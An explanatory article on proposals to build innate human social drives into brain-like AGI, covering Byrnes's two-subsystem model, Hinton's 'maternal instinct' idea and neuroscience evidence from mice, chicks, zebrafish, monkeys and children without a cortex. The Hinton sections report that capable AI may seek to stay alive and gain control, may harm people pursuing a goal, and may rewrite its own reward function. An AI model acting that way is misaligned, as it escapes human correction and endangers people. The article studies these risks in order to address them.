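# Copying human social drives into a new learning system

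## The proposal to copy human drives without copying a person

Some researchers propose giving a future artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work people do) the innate drives that lead people to care about one another. Neuroscientists would first work out how circuits in the human brain produce compassion, the desire for approval and perhaps a sense of fairness. Engineers would then write equivalents of those circuits into a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical machine that learns and makes choices using algorithms similar to the brain's. They would not copy any particular person's memories or character, so the machine would have to acquire its own.

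Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, has given the most detailed account. He offers it as a hypothesis and says that his confidence falls as it gets more specific. Nobody has yet built a brain-like AGI or fully specified the brain circuits behind human social drives. Whole brain emulation, by comparison, would run a detailed computer copy of one particular person's brain, including their memories and character. If an emulated person would care about others because the original did, then perhaps the circuits that produce this caring could also produce it in a machine that isn't a copy of anyone.

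### Rewards, drives and goals

Reinforcement learning is learning from good and bad outcomes. For example, a hungry visitor to a strange town tries a bakery and bites into a roll. The visitor's body is short of energy and the roll is rich in it, so an inborn brain circuit produces a signal that marks the outcome as good. That signal strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the bite. The next morning the visitor turns into the same street without much deliberation, and within a week has preferences about where to sit and which bread to buy.

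The reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what happens as good or bad, and so shapes the goals the system learns. In the bakery example, the score came from an innate drive, an inborn circuit that issues reward or punishment signals, such as those for pain or for eating when hungry. The drive isn't specific to bakeries. The visitor learned to want this one, and would have learned to want the noodle stall if it had been open. A goal such as getting out of debt is even less directly connected to drives. A person must learn about money for years before they can have that goal, though their drives helped make it matter to them.

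### A learning part and a steering part

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes applies this picture to the whole brain, dividing it by whether a region learns its contents from scratch. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and related areas, and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. Its learning algorithms are innate, but what they store and output is random at first, and the early outputs may only make the animal twitch. Experience tunes the stored contents and outputs over a lifetime.

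The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are laid down by the genome. Some of these circuits act alone, such as those that cause goosebumps when the skin is cold. Others work through the learning subsystem. According to Byrnes, when the body lacks food, the steering subsystem produces hunger, lowers fertility and sensitivity to pain, and begins to reward the cortex for getting something to eat. The steering subsystem supplies the innate drives, which explain why human and squirrel cortexes learn different things even if they learn in much the same way. As a deliberate oversimplification, Byrnes imagines a human brainstem that rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem that rewards burying nuts in autumn. Similarly, one machine learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on the reward signal and the data.

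The proposal depends on a hypothesis that neuroscience would have to test, that the social drives sit in a part of the brain that could be copied separately. If it is right, engineers would copy the innate drives from which compassion, approval-seeking, spite, norm-following and similar motives grow. They would leave out what the cortex learns over a lifetime, such as faces, French, a grudge against a cousin, views on capital punishment, and even the concept of altruism. Byrnes expects no neat match between inborn circuits and English words for feelings, so there is probably no distinct "loyalty circuit" to copy. The steering subsystem also has no direct access to learned concepts such as popularity or soy sauce, which makes it puzzling how an inborn circuit could respond to a friend's bad news.

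Byrnes thinks a machine needs only some parts of a steering subsystem to be intelligent. He thinks it probably needs curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an inborn pull of attention towards people and speech, but not sympathy or guilt. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social drives yet understand the world, and other people, perfectly well. Developers could also add drives that no animal has ever had, such as one for raising a company's bank balance. He therefore expects the machine to be clever, curious and indifferent to people, unless researchers find out how the social drives work and then persuade developers to include them.

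### A person, a set of drives, or a description of values

Emulation, the approach that copies the most, is described by Eth (2017) in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* as scanning a particular human's brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model on a computer. The result resembles the person scanned. Engineers must reproduce what the brain tissue does in great detail, but they need comparatively little theory and don't have to know which circuit makes the person kind. Emulated people are expected to care about others because a faithful copy would include the person's compassion, though Eth notes that this holds only to the extent that the person has such values. Eth also points out that psychology and psychiatry already have ways of screening for antisocial tendencies, and these would carry over to an emulation.

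To copy only the drives, researchers need a theory of how they work but not most of the brain's detail. They must know what signal the compassion circuit sends and under which conditions, then build something that sends it under the same conditions in a machine. Eth uses the term "neuromorphic AGI" for AGI that borrows features of the brain's architecture without copying a person, and he reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's judgement that it is the most dangerous kind. The objection is that it would be messier than software written from scratch, and so harder to align with chosen values, and that it would lack the compassion an emulation brings with it. The point about compassion assumes that the borrowed features exclude the social drives, which Byrnes proposes to include. It is harder to say whether including them would recover enough of what an emulation would have.

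Both of these routes try to give the machine motives of its own. A system could instead learn what people value and act on that. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) illustrate the case for this approach with a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. It does so because its designers left something out when they listed the family's goals, as anyone would. Sarma and Hay therefore favour a system that starts out uncertain about human values and refines its estimate by observation. They follow principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that the machine's only purpose should be to realise those values. Such a machine might treat people very well without having anything like sympathy. It would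 depend heavily on that one purpose and on correctly interpreting the behaviour of people, who often want contradictory things.

### Choosing the goals or choosing the drives

Byrnes divides the approaches slightly differently. In what he calls "controlled AGI", the designers choose the machine's goal. It might be to do whatever a supervisor asks, to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or to work out a person's deepest values and put them into effect. Learning descriptions of values therefore also counts as controlled AGI. The designers then use the reward function, tools for inspecting the machine's internal states and anything else available to make the machine pursue the goal.

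In "social-instinct AGI", the designers choose the drives from which the machine's goals develop. They could not list those goals in advance, just as parents cannot list the goals their newborn will have. Their confidence would come from understanding how certain drives, combined with certain experiences, tend to produce an adult who cares about other people. They would presumably edit the set of drives before installing it, since few people would want to pass on the lust for power or the pleasure of seeing a rival fail.

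Byrnes recommends work on both controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI, partly because the two approaches can be combined. A machine with a controlled goal might also have social drives as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour, and the inspection tools that controlled AGI needs would help to debug a social-instinct one. The other reason is that building a controlled AGI may turn out to be impossible. Nature has no example of one, but it has a great many examples of social drives producing altruism, at least some of the time. Byrnes is relatively more optimistic about social drives for this reason, though he says it is hard to be sure.

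Byrnes starts by arguing that if humans can bring about a good future, then systems that are sufficiently like humans can too. This won't reassure people who doubt that humanity is heading anywhere good, and neither will emulation, since an emulation is a person. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how similar is sufficient. If a machine fell inside the normal human range in every respect, designers could expect it to behave as people do. Byrnes concedes that no social-instinct AGI will meet that condition. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, it may have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull, and the researchers copying the drives will probably miss some. He suggests that a realistic hope may be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

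The safety argument then requires an explanation of how particular drives combine with particular experience to produce moral intuitions, in enough detail to show which departures from the human pattern are harmless. Byrnes compares that explanation to a whole textbook that nobody has written. The short argument therefore gives a reason to think the project is worth attempting, but very little reason to trust any particular machine the project produces.

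### Where the idea came from

Sarma and Hay made an early version of this proposal. They divided human values into those shared with other mammals, those added by human cognition, and those produced by several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian values, they drew on affective neuroscience, the study of emotional systems in animal brains, and especially on Jaak Panksepp's work. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), lists Panksepp's seven systems as play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. Sarma and Hay also distinguished two ideas that critics tend to confuse. Anthropomorphic bias is the assumption that any AI will behave like a person, while anthropomorphic design means deliberately building an AI that shares important features with the human mind.

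Sarma and Hay's work is less like the present proposal than it may seem, because they mostly use mammalian values as a first guess about what people want. The machine would infer human values by watching people, and a better first guess would let it learn from fewer examples and do less damage while learning. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) restates the idea in those terms. Elsewhere, however, Sarma and Hay imagine a system built around "a core mammalian goal structure" and guided by mammalian values merged with machine cognition. There, the mammalian part looks like the machine's own motivation. The difference matters because a machine that can predict what mothers will do, using an excellent model of maternal care, may still not care about anybody.

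In 2017 David Jilk and his co-authors came closer to the current proposal. Writing about neuromorphic AGI, they argued that the usual warning against thinking of AI in human terms does not apply to a machine that imitates the essential computations of human cognition, and that safety depends on reasoning about such a machine by analogy with people. They suggested that efforts to make the machine friendly to humans could focus on basic drives that promote social interaction, and that a machine with these drives might then grow up in a loving human family.

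They also suggested that the social drives may be essential for the machine to develop intelligence. Byrnes disagrees, at least in emphasis. If a brain-like machine needs social drives to become intelligent, developers will have to include some for commercial reasons, and safety researchers need only influence which ones. If Byrnes's sociopaths are a fair guide, a developer in a hurry can leave out all the social drives and still get a capable product. The two views overlap slightly, because Byrnes does think a machine may need a pull of attention towards faces and voices, which is arguably a very thin social drive. But paying attention to a person's face is very different from caring whether that person is in pain.

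Byrnes set out his version in a series of posts on the safety of brain-like AGI. He added that researchers should look for the social drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and should explain them as algorithms. An explanation of compassion, for example, should include the circuit's inputs and the signal it outputs. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says he has made good progress since first writing the post, citing a theory of laughter and a sketch of how the social drives might work, but that a great deal remains to be done.

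Others besides him now propose the general idea. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might contribute to AI safety, proposes inferring human reward functions, building the useful ones into AI systems and discarding those behind aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. It credits Sarma and Hay, and shares their view that alignment does not require an exact copy of human drives.

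### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, brought the idea to a general audience. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, he called for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He said developers had thought only about intelligence and needed to think about "the rest of what's in a being".

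*'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks people who plan to stay dominant over such systems will fail because the systems will be much smarter than they are. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He also argues that most AI systems with a maternal instinct would keep it even if they could remove it, because a mother who does not want her child to die would not want to become someone who would let it die.

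The analogy shows clearly what sort of relationship the proposal is after, but it offers little help with the engineering. A crying baby can influence its mother because evolution equipped her to respond, and somebody would have to equip the machine to do the same. Entrepreneur noted that Hinton said he did not know how to do this technically, only that researchers had to work on it. Panksepp's list of mammalian systems includes care, so the maternal instinct is at least a candidate for the kind of study that Sarma and Hay had in mind. Byrnes's programme attempts the technical part that Hinton leaves open.

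Hinton has kept returning to the theme in 2026. TechCentral.ie (2026) mentions a Canadian radio segment in February and quotes his remark that one can fire an assistant but not one's mother. By June, according to *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026), his attention had moved from how to restrain AI to why a superintelligence would want to treat people well. In September, in an *Atlantic* interview summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said that current systems lack this motive altogether and that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not human well-being. He gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that people wanted the reduction for their own sake. Hinton treats concern for human well-being as something needed in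 addition to the intelligence to understand the request, and thinks that without it greater intelligence may not make anyone safer.

Hinton spoke at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, again contrasts the obedient assistant with a mother caring for a helpless baby. In 2025 he had expected most AI mothers to keep their instinct, but he seems to have become less sure. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned in Tenerife whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last once a system could modify its own code. The same doubt applies to every drive that Byrnes would copy, because a machine that can rewrite its code may also be able to rewrite its reward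 function.

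## Whether social drives sit in a separable part of the brain

Researchers can copy the drives without copying a person only if the human brain contains circuits for social motives that exist before a child has learned anything about other people. Those circuits must also be distinct enough for researchers to describe them without describing a whole cortex. Inborn circuits for compassion would fail this second condition if they were scattered through the cortex among the things people learn. Byrnes thinks the human brain meets both conditions, because he places the social drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

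Most of the direct evidence comes from mice, because researchers can switch on chosen cells in a living mouse and watch what it does. In optogenetics, they use a virus to give one type of cell a light-sensitive protein, then activate those cells with light from an optical fibre. Electrodes are less precise because, as *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* explains, electric current also activates nerve fibres that only pass through the area. This makes it harder to tell which cells caused the behaviour.

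### Turning care and attack on and off

A male mouse that has never mated typically attacks pups. Around the time a litter he has fathered is due, he stops attacking and looks after pups for a few weeks. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, linked this change to cells at the front of the hypothalamus that produce galanin, a signalling molecule. They made these cells light-sensitive in six virgin males and switched on a light whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light and in 18 of 19 trials without it. They also groomed the pups for long periods when the light was on.

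The researchers then killed galanin cells in other males with a toxin and tested them three weeks after mating. Only 2 of the 14 males that lost more than half of these cells cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Killing a similar number of another cell type in the same area did not affect parenting, so general damage to the area can't explain the result.

These experiments show that the cells matter for care, but another part of the study gives better evidence on whether care is inborn. Wu and colleagues bred males with a faulty vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones. As virgins, these males rarely attacked pups, and many of them built nests, fetched the pups and crouched over them. The circuits for parental care were apparently in place before the males had ever been fathers, and in normal virgin males signals from that organ suppress these circuits. Every mouse has some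 experience of parenting because it starts life in a nest, but lying in a nest is unlikely to teach it how to build one.

Studies of females support the same conclusion. According to *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, hormones acting on the galanin cells are critical for the onset of parenting, so a female's body prepares her to parent before she encounters her pups. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025) identifies a second group of hypothalamic cells that act on the galanin cells. Activating this second group in mothers, with no pups present, raised the share of active galanin cells from 7.7% to 48.1%.

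In male mice, attack and mounting can both be triggered from the lower outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, an area about 0.7 millimetres long. *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011) reports that stimulating neurons there with light made males attack other males, females and inanimate objects. Caltech researchers later found that strong light on one genetically identified type of cell in the area triggers attacks, and *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* notes that weaker light makes males mount instead. An engineer who copied those cells as an aggression drive would also copy part of a mating drive.

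Stimulating cells in the preoptic area, close to the parenting cells, can also trigger mating behavior. Supplementary videos to *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating* (2025) show male mice mounting a female and a ball during stimulation. *Cupid's quiver*, a review of rodent mating, describes preoptic cells that, when stimulated, made mice mount juvenile mice and even rats, but not a toy mouse.

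Stimulating these cells can start an attack on a ball or another inanimate target with no rival present, so other circuits must normally detect the rival. Triggering an attack is therefore at least partly separate from judging when to attack. A copy of compassion would likewise need whatever detects that somebody is suffering, which may be much harder to find than the cells that respond once suffering is detected.

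Stimulation is also a poor guide to where a drive originates, because activating a group of cells can produce a behavior even if those cells normally act on signals from elsewhere. *Current Views of Hypothalamic Contributions to the Control of Motivated Behaviors* points out that activating certain cells in the medial amygdala also produces attacks, and Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem. His division can accommodate this if learned circuits in the amygdala trigger an inborn reaction further down. Alternatively, part of the amygdala may be inborn, in which case he has drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

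Most of these experiments measure actions, whereas a drive in Byrnes's sense is a source of reward that changes what an animal wants. In male mice that had learned to seek out a chance to attack, silencing the ventromedial site reduced the seeking, and stimulating it made them seek faster. The site therefore affects learned pursuit as well as fighting, which makes it more like a drive. The parenting results are less complete. Stimulating the galanin cells produced grooming but no other parental behaviour, and fathers groomed their pups more but crouched over them less. These cells also have extensive two-way connections with other emotional and hormonal circuits, according to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (2024). Researchers can identify the cells separately, but a working copy would have to reproduce much of what those connections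 supply.

### Animals and children without a cortex

Several social behaviors can survive the loss of the cortex, which suggests that the drives behind them come from elsewhere in the brain. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews animals and children with little or no cortex. Rats without one look normal to a casual observer in an ordinary cage. They groom, play, swim and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate with a normal partner, although parts of the usual sequence are missing or clumsy. Females that lose their cortex soon after birth can still raise pups to maturity, with some deficits in mothering. Merker reports that much of this is also true of cats.

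The mother rats are the strongest case, because they never had a working cortex in which to learn about mothering. Their behaviour shows that the basic motive doesn't require the cortex, but not that the hypothalamus and brainstem are sufficient for it. The surgeons left the basal ganglia in place, and Merker says that some of these behaviours depend on them. The basal ganglia include the striatum, which belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem. These rats could also still learn, and did as well as normal rats on a number of tests.

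The nearest human equivalent is hydranencephaly, in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing, often because of a stroke before birth, and fluid fills the space. Merker relied partly on a 1999 study by Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who examined four such children and judged them all conscious. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, says that nobody had documented such children's abilities at home before. Andersson reports that in familiar surroundings the children interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering.

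Merker also joined an internet group for the children's parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages and spent a week with five of the families. He saw children smile, laugh, fuss and cry in response to events. They reacted differently to familiar people than to strangers, and a familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some preferred a particular toy or tune.

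Merker doubts that the little cortex that often survives in hydranencephaly is responsible for some of this, because the children generally hear better than they see, even though visual cortex survives most often and auditory cortex rarely does. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Gamper described in 1926. She smiled as other children do, but a post-mortem found no neural tissue above the thalamus, which itself did not work. She is better evidence for Byrnes than the rats are, because she lacked the striatum as well as the cortex, so her smile must have come from circuits lower down.

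The observations are evidence of inborn pleasure and distress, human ways of expressing them, and a response to familiar people that the children presumably learned with the brain tissue they had. But smiling doesn't show compassion, and the observations don't include children comforting anyone or feeling guilty. Merker prints a photograph of a three-year-old girl reacting as her parents place her baby brother in her arms, but her parents were also facing her attentively, so the photograph can't show whether she was responding to him or to them. Much of the evidence also comes from people who love the children and look hard for signs of response. They are good at noticing small changes, but they may also see responses that aren't there.

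### Prefrontal damage in infancy

The children without a cortex suggest that social feeling begins below it, but two adults in Iowa suggest that the regions below it aren't enough for normal social behaviour. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (1999), by Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, describes these adults, who had damage before the age of 16 months to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. One had a tumour removed from the right frontal lobe at three months. Anderson and colleagues report an excellent recovery and normal early development, but by the age of nine the child generally lacked motivation and had limited social interactions.

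As adults, both patients had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour. Greene and Haidt (2002) recount that the patients lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes violent, without apparent remorse. The patients took little account of the future consequences of their decisions, and attempts to change their behaviour failed.

People who suffer similar damage as adults also behave badly, but they still know the social rules they are breaking. The two patients with early damage had defective social and moral reasoning, which the researchers put at the level of a 10-year-old's. The University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* reports this estimate and warns that two people are too few for firm conclusions.

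These cases fit at least two accounts of where the drives come from. Remorse and concern for others may originate in the prefrontal cortex, in which case the damage destroyed them. Or the hypothalamus and brainstem may have produced the right signals throughout childhood, but the cortex that should have learned from them was missing. The contrast with adult patients fits the second account well, since someone whose cortex worked until the age of 40 would already have learned the rules, but it doesn't rule out the first. The patients also had abnormal bodily responses in situations involving punishment, which could mean that the inborn reaction was weak or that the cortex failed to anticipate the punishment and so didn't trigger the reaction. A better test would compare how such people react to something that needs little interpretation, such as a baby's scream, with how they react to a story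 about someone else's misfortune.

Damage to the cortex can also disable circuits elsewhere. Merker describes cats that stop responding to anything they see on one side after surgeons remove visual areas from the opposite half of the cortex. A further small cut in the midbrain restores their ability to turn towards moving objects. The midbrain could still guide the cat's eyes after the first operation, but the operation had upset the balance of signals reaching it. A missing social response after cortical damage might likewise come from a disturbed brainstem. Nobody has shown this in the Iowa patients, but the possibility is a reason not to infer a drive's location directly from the location of an injury.

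The cortex also regulates the reactions that lower areas produce. Merker notes that deliberate effort can suppress an impulse, although strong fear, hunger or pain may overcome that effort. Researchers know less about the pathways, at least for social behaviour. *Cupid's quiver* reports that the touch area of the mouse cortex sends fibres to the ventromedial hypothalamus, but that nobody has recorded their effect there. The clearest demonstration of control by a higher area involves the lateral septum, a forebrain area outside the cortex. Activating its fibres to the ventromedial hypothalamus stopped attacks immediately but had little effect on mounting, according to Neuroscience News' *Origins of “Rage” Identified in Brain*, which reprints the abstract of a 2016 experiment.

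A machine with a perfect copy of the social drives could still develop like the two Iowa patients if the part of it that corresponds to the prefrontal cortex worked badly, or if the drives' signals never reached that part. Byrnes partly allows for this in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, where he says that the main reward signal reaches only part of the learning architecture, and that the steering subsystem probably helps to set that architecture up. The engineers would therefore have to copy some of the wiring between the steering and learning subsystems along with the drives.

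### Rival accounts of what is inborn

Byrnes's case for a clean division also rests on an argument about what genes can do. To a mouse, an approaching bird of prey looks like a dark blob expanding in the upper part of its view. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise such blobs, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will store the pattern, so it can't connect those neurons to an escape circuit. Instead, it builds a crude blob detector into the brainstem and connects that to the escape circuit. Byrnes finds a similar arrangement in fruit flies, where smells go to one area that learns and another that produces innate responses. If he is right, the cortex contains no inborn knowledge about people, and the researchers can leave its contents out. But the argument assumes that the cortex starts with random contents, which some of his rivals dispute.

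Many evolutionary psychologists believe that the mind contains a large number of specialised mechanisms, or modules, that evolved to solve particular problems. The best-known proposal, by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, is a mechanism for detecting people who take a benefit without doing what was required in return. They found that people who struggle with an abstract logic puzzle often solve it easily when the task is to catch a cheat. People might learn this skill from a lifetime of dealing with others, so the result doesn't prove that the mechanism is inborn. If it is inborn, the whole species shares it, and researchers could in principle copy it without copying any particular person. But the job would be much bigger than Byrnes expects, because they might have to copy inborn ways of thinking about people that are spread through the cortex, as well as inborn rewards.

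The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea of separate inborn emotions. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes an instance of anger or guilt by interpreting sensations from the body with concepts it has learned, many of them from its culture. She can accept the mouse experiments, because a mouse can attack without feeling anger. Byrnes doesn't expect circuits to match English emotion words either, but he still believes that specific inborn reactions underlie what those words describe. If Barrett is right, there is no guilt circuit to copy. Engineers could give a machine something like pleasant and unpleasant bodily states, but it would have to learn guilt from the people around it, and whether it did would depend heavily on its body and upbringing.

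Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has argued with Byrnes about how many drives are innate. Cannell thinks hunger, thirst and similar drives can't train a brain by themselves, because they stop once satisfied. In his view, the main motive for learning is some mixture of curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment is an agent's control over what happens next, measured as the greatest possible mutual information between its actions and the later state of the world. An agent choosing among four doors has two bits of empowerment if each door leads to a different room, because its choice determines which room it enters, and none if all four lead to the same corridor.

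Cannell uses this to explain much of social life. A child who has learned to predict other people will try to influence them, and status is roughly a measure of influence, so the desire for status doesn't need its own circuit. Byrnes thinks it probably has one, and cites the Arabian babbler, a bird that also competes for status. The example doesn't settle the question, because influence is useful to babblers too.

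Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether a learner needs an inborn pull towards people and speech. Byrnes wants one because a purely curious machine might otherwise study the patterns in pebbles forever. Cannell replies that infants hear speech all day and any competent learner would pick it up, so an inborn detector could only speed up the learning.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree less about compassion. Cannell accepts that altruism involves some inborn circuitry, that a machine could be highly capable without it, and that designers should try to include something like it. He describes this circuitry as a mechanism that uses the brain's learned model of what other people want and mixes those wants into the agent's own. Because the mechanism depends on that learned model, he expects it to be more fragile than curiosity and possibly hard to keep working as a machine becomes more capable.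 He sees little need to copy the other emotional circuits. If he is right, the neuroscience would be much easier, because researchers would need to find one mechanism rather than the many that Byrnes suspects exist.

If Cannell is right, though, the editing would be harder. On Byrnes's view, designers could leave out an inborn pleasure in status if they found one. On Cannell's, there is no such drive to leave out, and a machine that enjoys having control would come to want influence over people once it understood them well enough. Byrnes also thinks that almost any other drive can lead an agent to want power as a means to an end. So on either view, designers could not reliably make a machine unambitious by leaving out a drive for status.

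## How an inborn circuit could recognise a person and read their feelings

A woman blushes when her friend Jun tells her that Xiu likes her. If Byrnes is right about where the social drives sit, the circuit that triggers this reaction is in her hypothalamus or brainstem and was there when she was born. But she had to learn what Jun's words mean, including who Xiu is and what it is to like someone, and that knowledge is in her cortex. An inborn circuit therefore has to respond to a pattern of brain activity that none of her ancestors had.

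Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he describes a person's whole understanding of the world as a large data structure without labels. An inborn circuit might tell that one entry concerns sounds and another sights, because different areas of the cortex handle different senses, but it would need to know far more than that. If Jun had said that Fang liked her, the woman's brain would have built the thought from the same kinds of data, and she might have felt dread.

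The genome can't connect the neurons that represent Xiu to the blushing circuit, just as it can't connect a mouse's learned picture of a bird of prey to an escape circuit. She could learn the connection, but only if something supplied the signal that a learning algorithm needs to correct its errors. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes admits that the problem may have no solution within his model of the brain. In that case the cortex must start with contents that aren't random, which many evolutionary psychologists would expect.

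His proposed solution has four parts. He is very confident about the inborn detectors for other people and the learned circuits that extend those detectors to people who aren't present. He is fairly confident about the other two, which both involve controlling attention.

### Inborn detectors for other people

The detectors take in raw data from the eyes, ears, nose and skin and set off inborn reactions. The genome lays down their wiring, so they need no training. They are crude, like the mouse's blob detector. What Byrnes calls a spider detector can respond to a centipede and may miss a real spider that keeps still. He expects people to have similar detectors for faces, voices, gait and touch, and one for being looked at. Detecting another animal's gaze would be useful to many species. For example, a mouse should stop hiding and run once a fox has turned towards it.

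Byrnes thinks these detectors all switch on one signal in the steering subsystem. He labels this signal "thinking of a conspecific", meaning another member of the same species, and guesses it is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where mice have their parenting cells. To find it, researchers could locate one detector, such as the one for faces, and study each area it sends signals to.

Chicks are good animals for testing whether such detectors are inborn, because researchers can keep them in the dark from hatching until the test. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that two-day-old chicks that had never seen a human or chick face preferred human faces to scrambled images with the same colours and spatial frequencies. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* compares how newly hatched chicks and human newborns respond to the same human faces and matched visual noise, and treats the results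 as support for an unlearned preference for faces in some vertebrates.

These preferences are as crude as Byrnes's account requires. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in darkness approach points of light that move like a hen, but also ones that move like a cat. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, found that inexperienced chicks prefer a stuffed chick to a badly scrambled version of it. Some preferences may also be short-lived. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, tested three breeds within a day of hatching and at three days, and describe a transient window in which chicks prefer objects that change speed. A detector that fades within days could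 still be useful if the chick had already learned from it which animal to follow.

The location Byrnes proposes for the detectors is less certain. *Face processing in animal models* describes neurons in chicks with no experience of faces that respond more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted or asymmetric one. These neurons are in the caudolateral nidopallium, a forebrain area that researchers often compare to the human prefrontal cortex and that Byrnes would expect to learn its contents from scratch. *Face detection mechanisms* cites brain-wave recordings from human babies one to four days old, whose response to face-like patterns also seemed to come partly from the cortex. Such recordings locate activity only approximately. In both species, the forebrain might be passing on a signal from a detector lower in the brain, but nobody seems to have confirmed this or ruled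 it out.

### A complete route in zebrafish

A zebrafish circuit comes closer to what Byrnes describes, because researchers have traced it from a visual trigger to the hypothalamus. Zebrafish start to swim in shoals at about two weeks old. They move in short bursts, and a projected black dot attracts them strongly if it also moves in bursts, but only weakly if it glides. Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022), in *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, recorded individual neurons while fish watched such dots. Neurons that responded more to bursts than to gliding were most densely packed in the dorsal thalamus. They responded best at about 1.2 bursts a second, which is close to a young fish's typical rate of about 1.25.

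The researchers used electron microscope images of a larva's brain to trace 34 neurons in this part of the thalamus. Many of these neurons' inputs came from the optic tectum, the fish's equivalent of the superior colliculus, and eight of the neurons sent fibres to the rostral hypothalamus. Larvae raised alone also developed neurons that responded most strongly to fish-like motion, so they did not have to learn this response from other fish. Destroying cells in either the tectum or this part of the thalamus greatly reduced the fish's attraction to the dots. The fish still kept their distance at close range and fled from looming shapes.

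The circuit has a crude visual trigger, needs no social training and leads to the hypothalamus, all of which Byrnes's account requires. But it detects only that something moves like a fish. Zebrafish need other pathways to deal with a particular individual. *Virtual social interaction reveals that the dorsal habenula-IPN pathway is essential* (April 2026) identifies one they need to target an opponent.

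### Faces in the primate midbrain

Byrnes expects the human visual detectors to be in or near the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Experiments on monkeys seemed to support him. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues recorded 605 neurons there, and 216 responded to images (*Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, 2014). Three dark blobs on a bright oval produced the fastest responses. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the colliculus might be an inborn face detector that works before the visual cortex has developed.

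In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with better controls. They recorded 222 neurons in the colliculus of two macaques while showing them 150 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and spatial frequency. By 60 milliseconds after an image appeared, about half of the neurons were distinguishing between categories, and almost all of those responded most strongly to faces. Object and face areas in the temporal cortex typically need 80 to 100 milliseconds. A classifier using the neurons' firing could tell faces from other images with 80% accuracy at 60 milliseconds and 92% at 100.

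The researchers then temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The colliculus lost almost all of its responses to images, along with its preference for faces. The colliculus also gets some signals straight from the eye, so an inborn detector that used those should have kept working.

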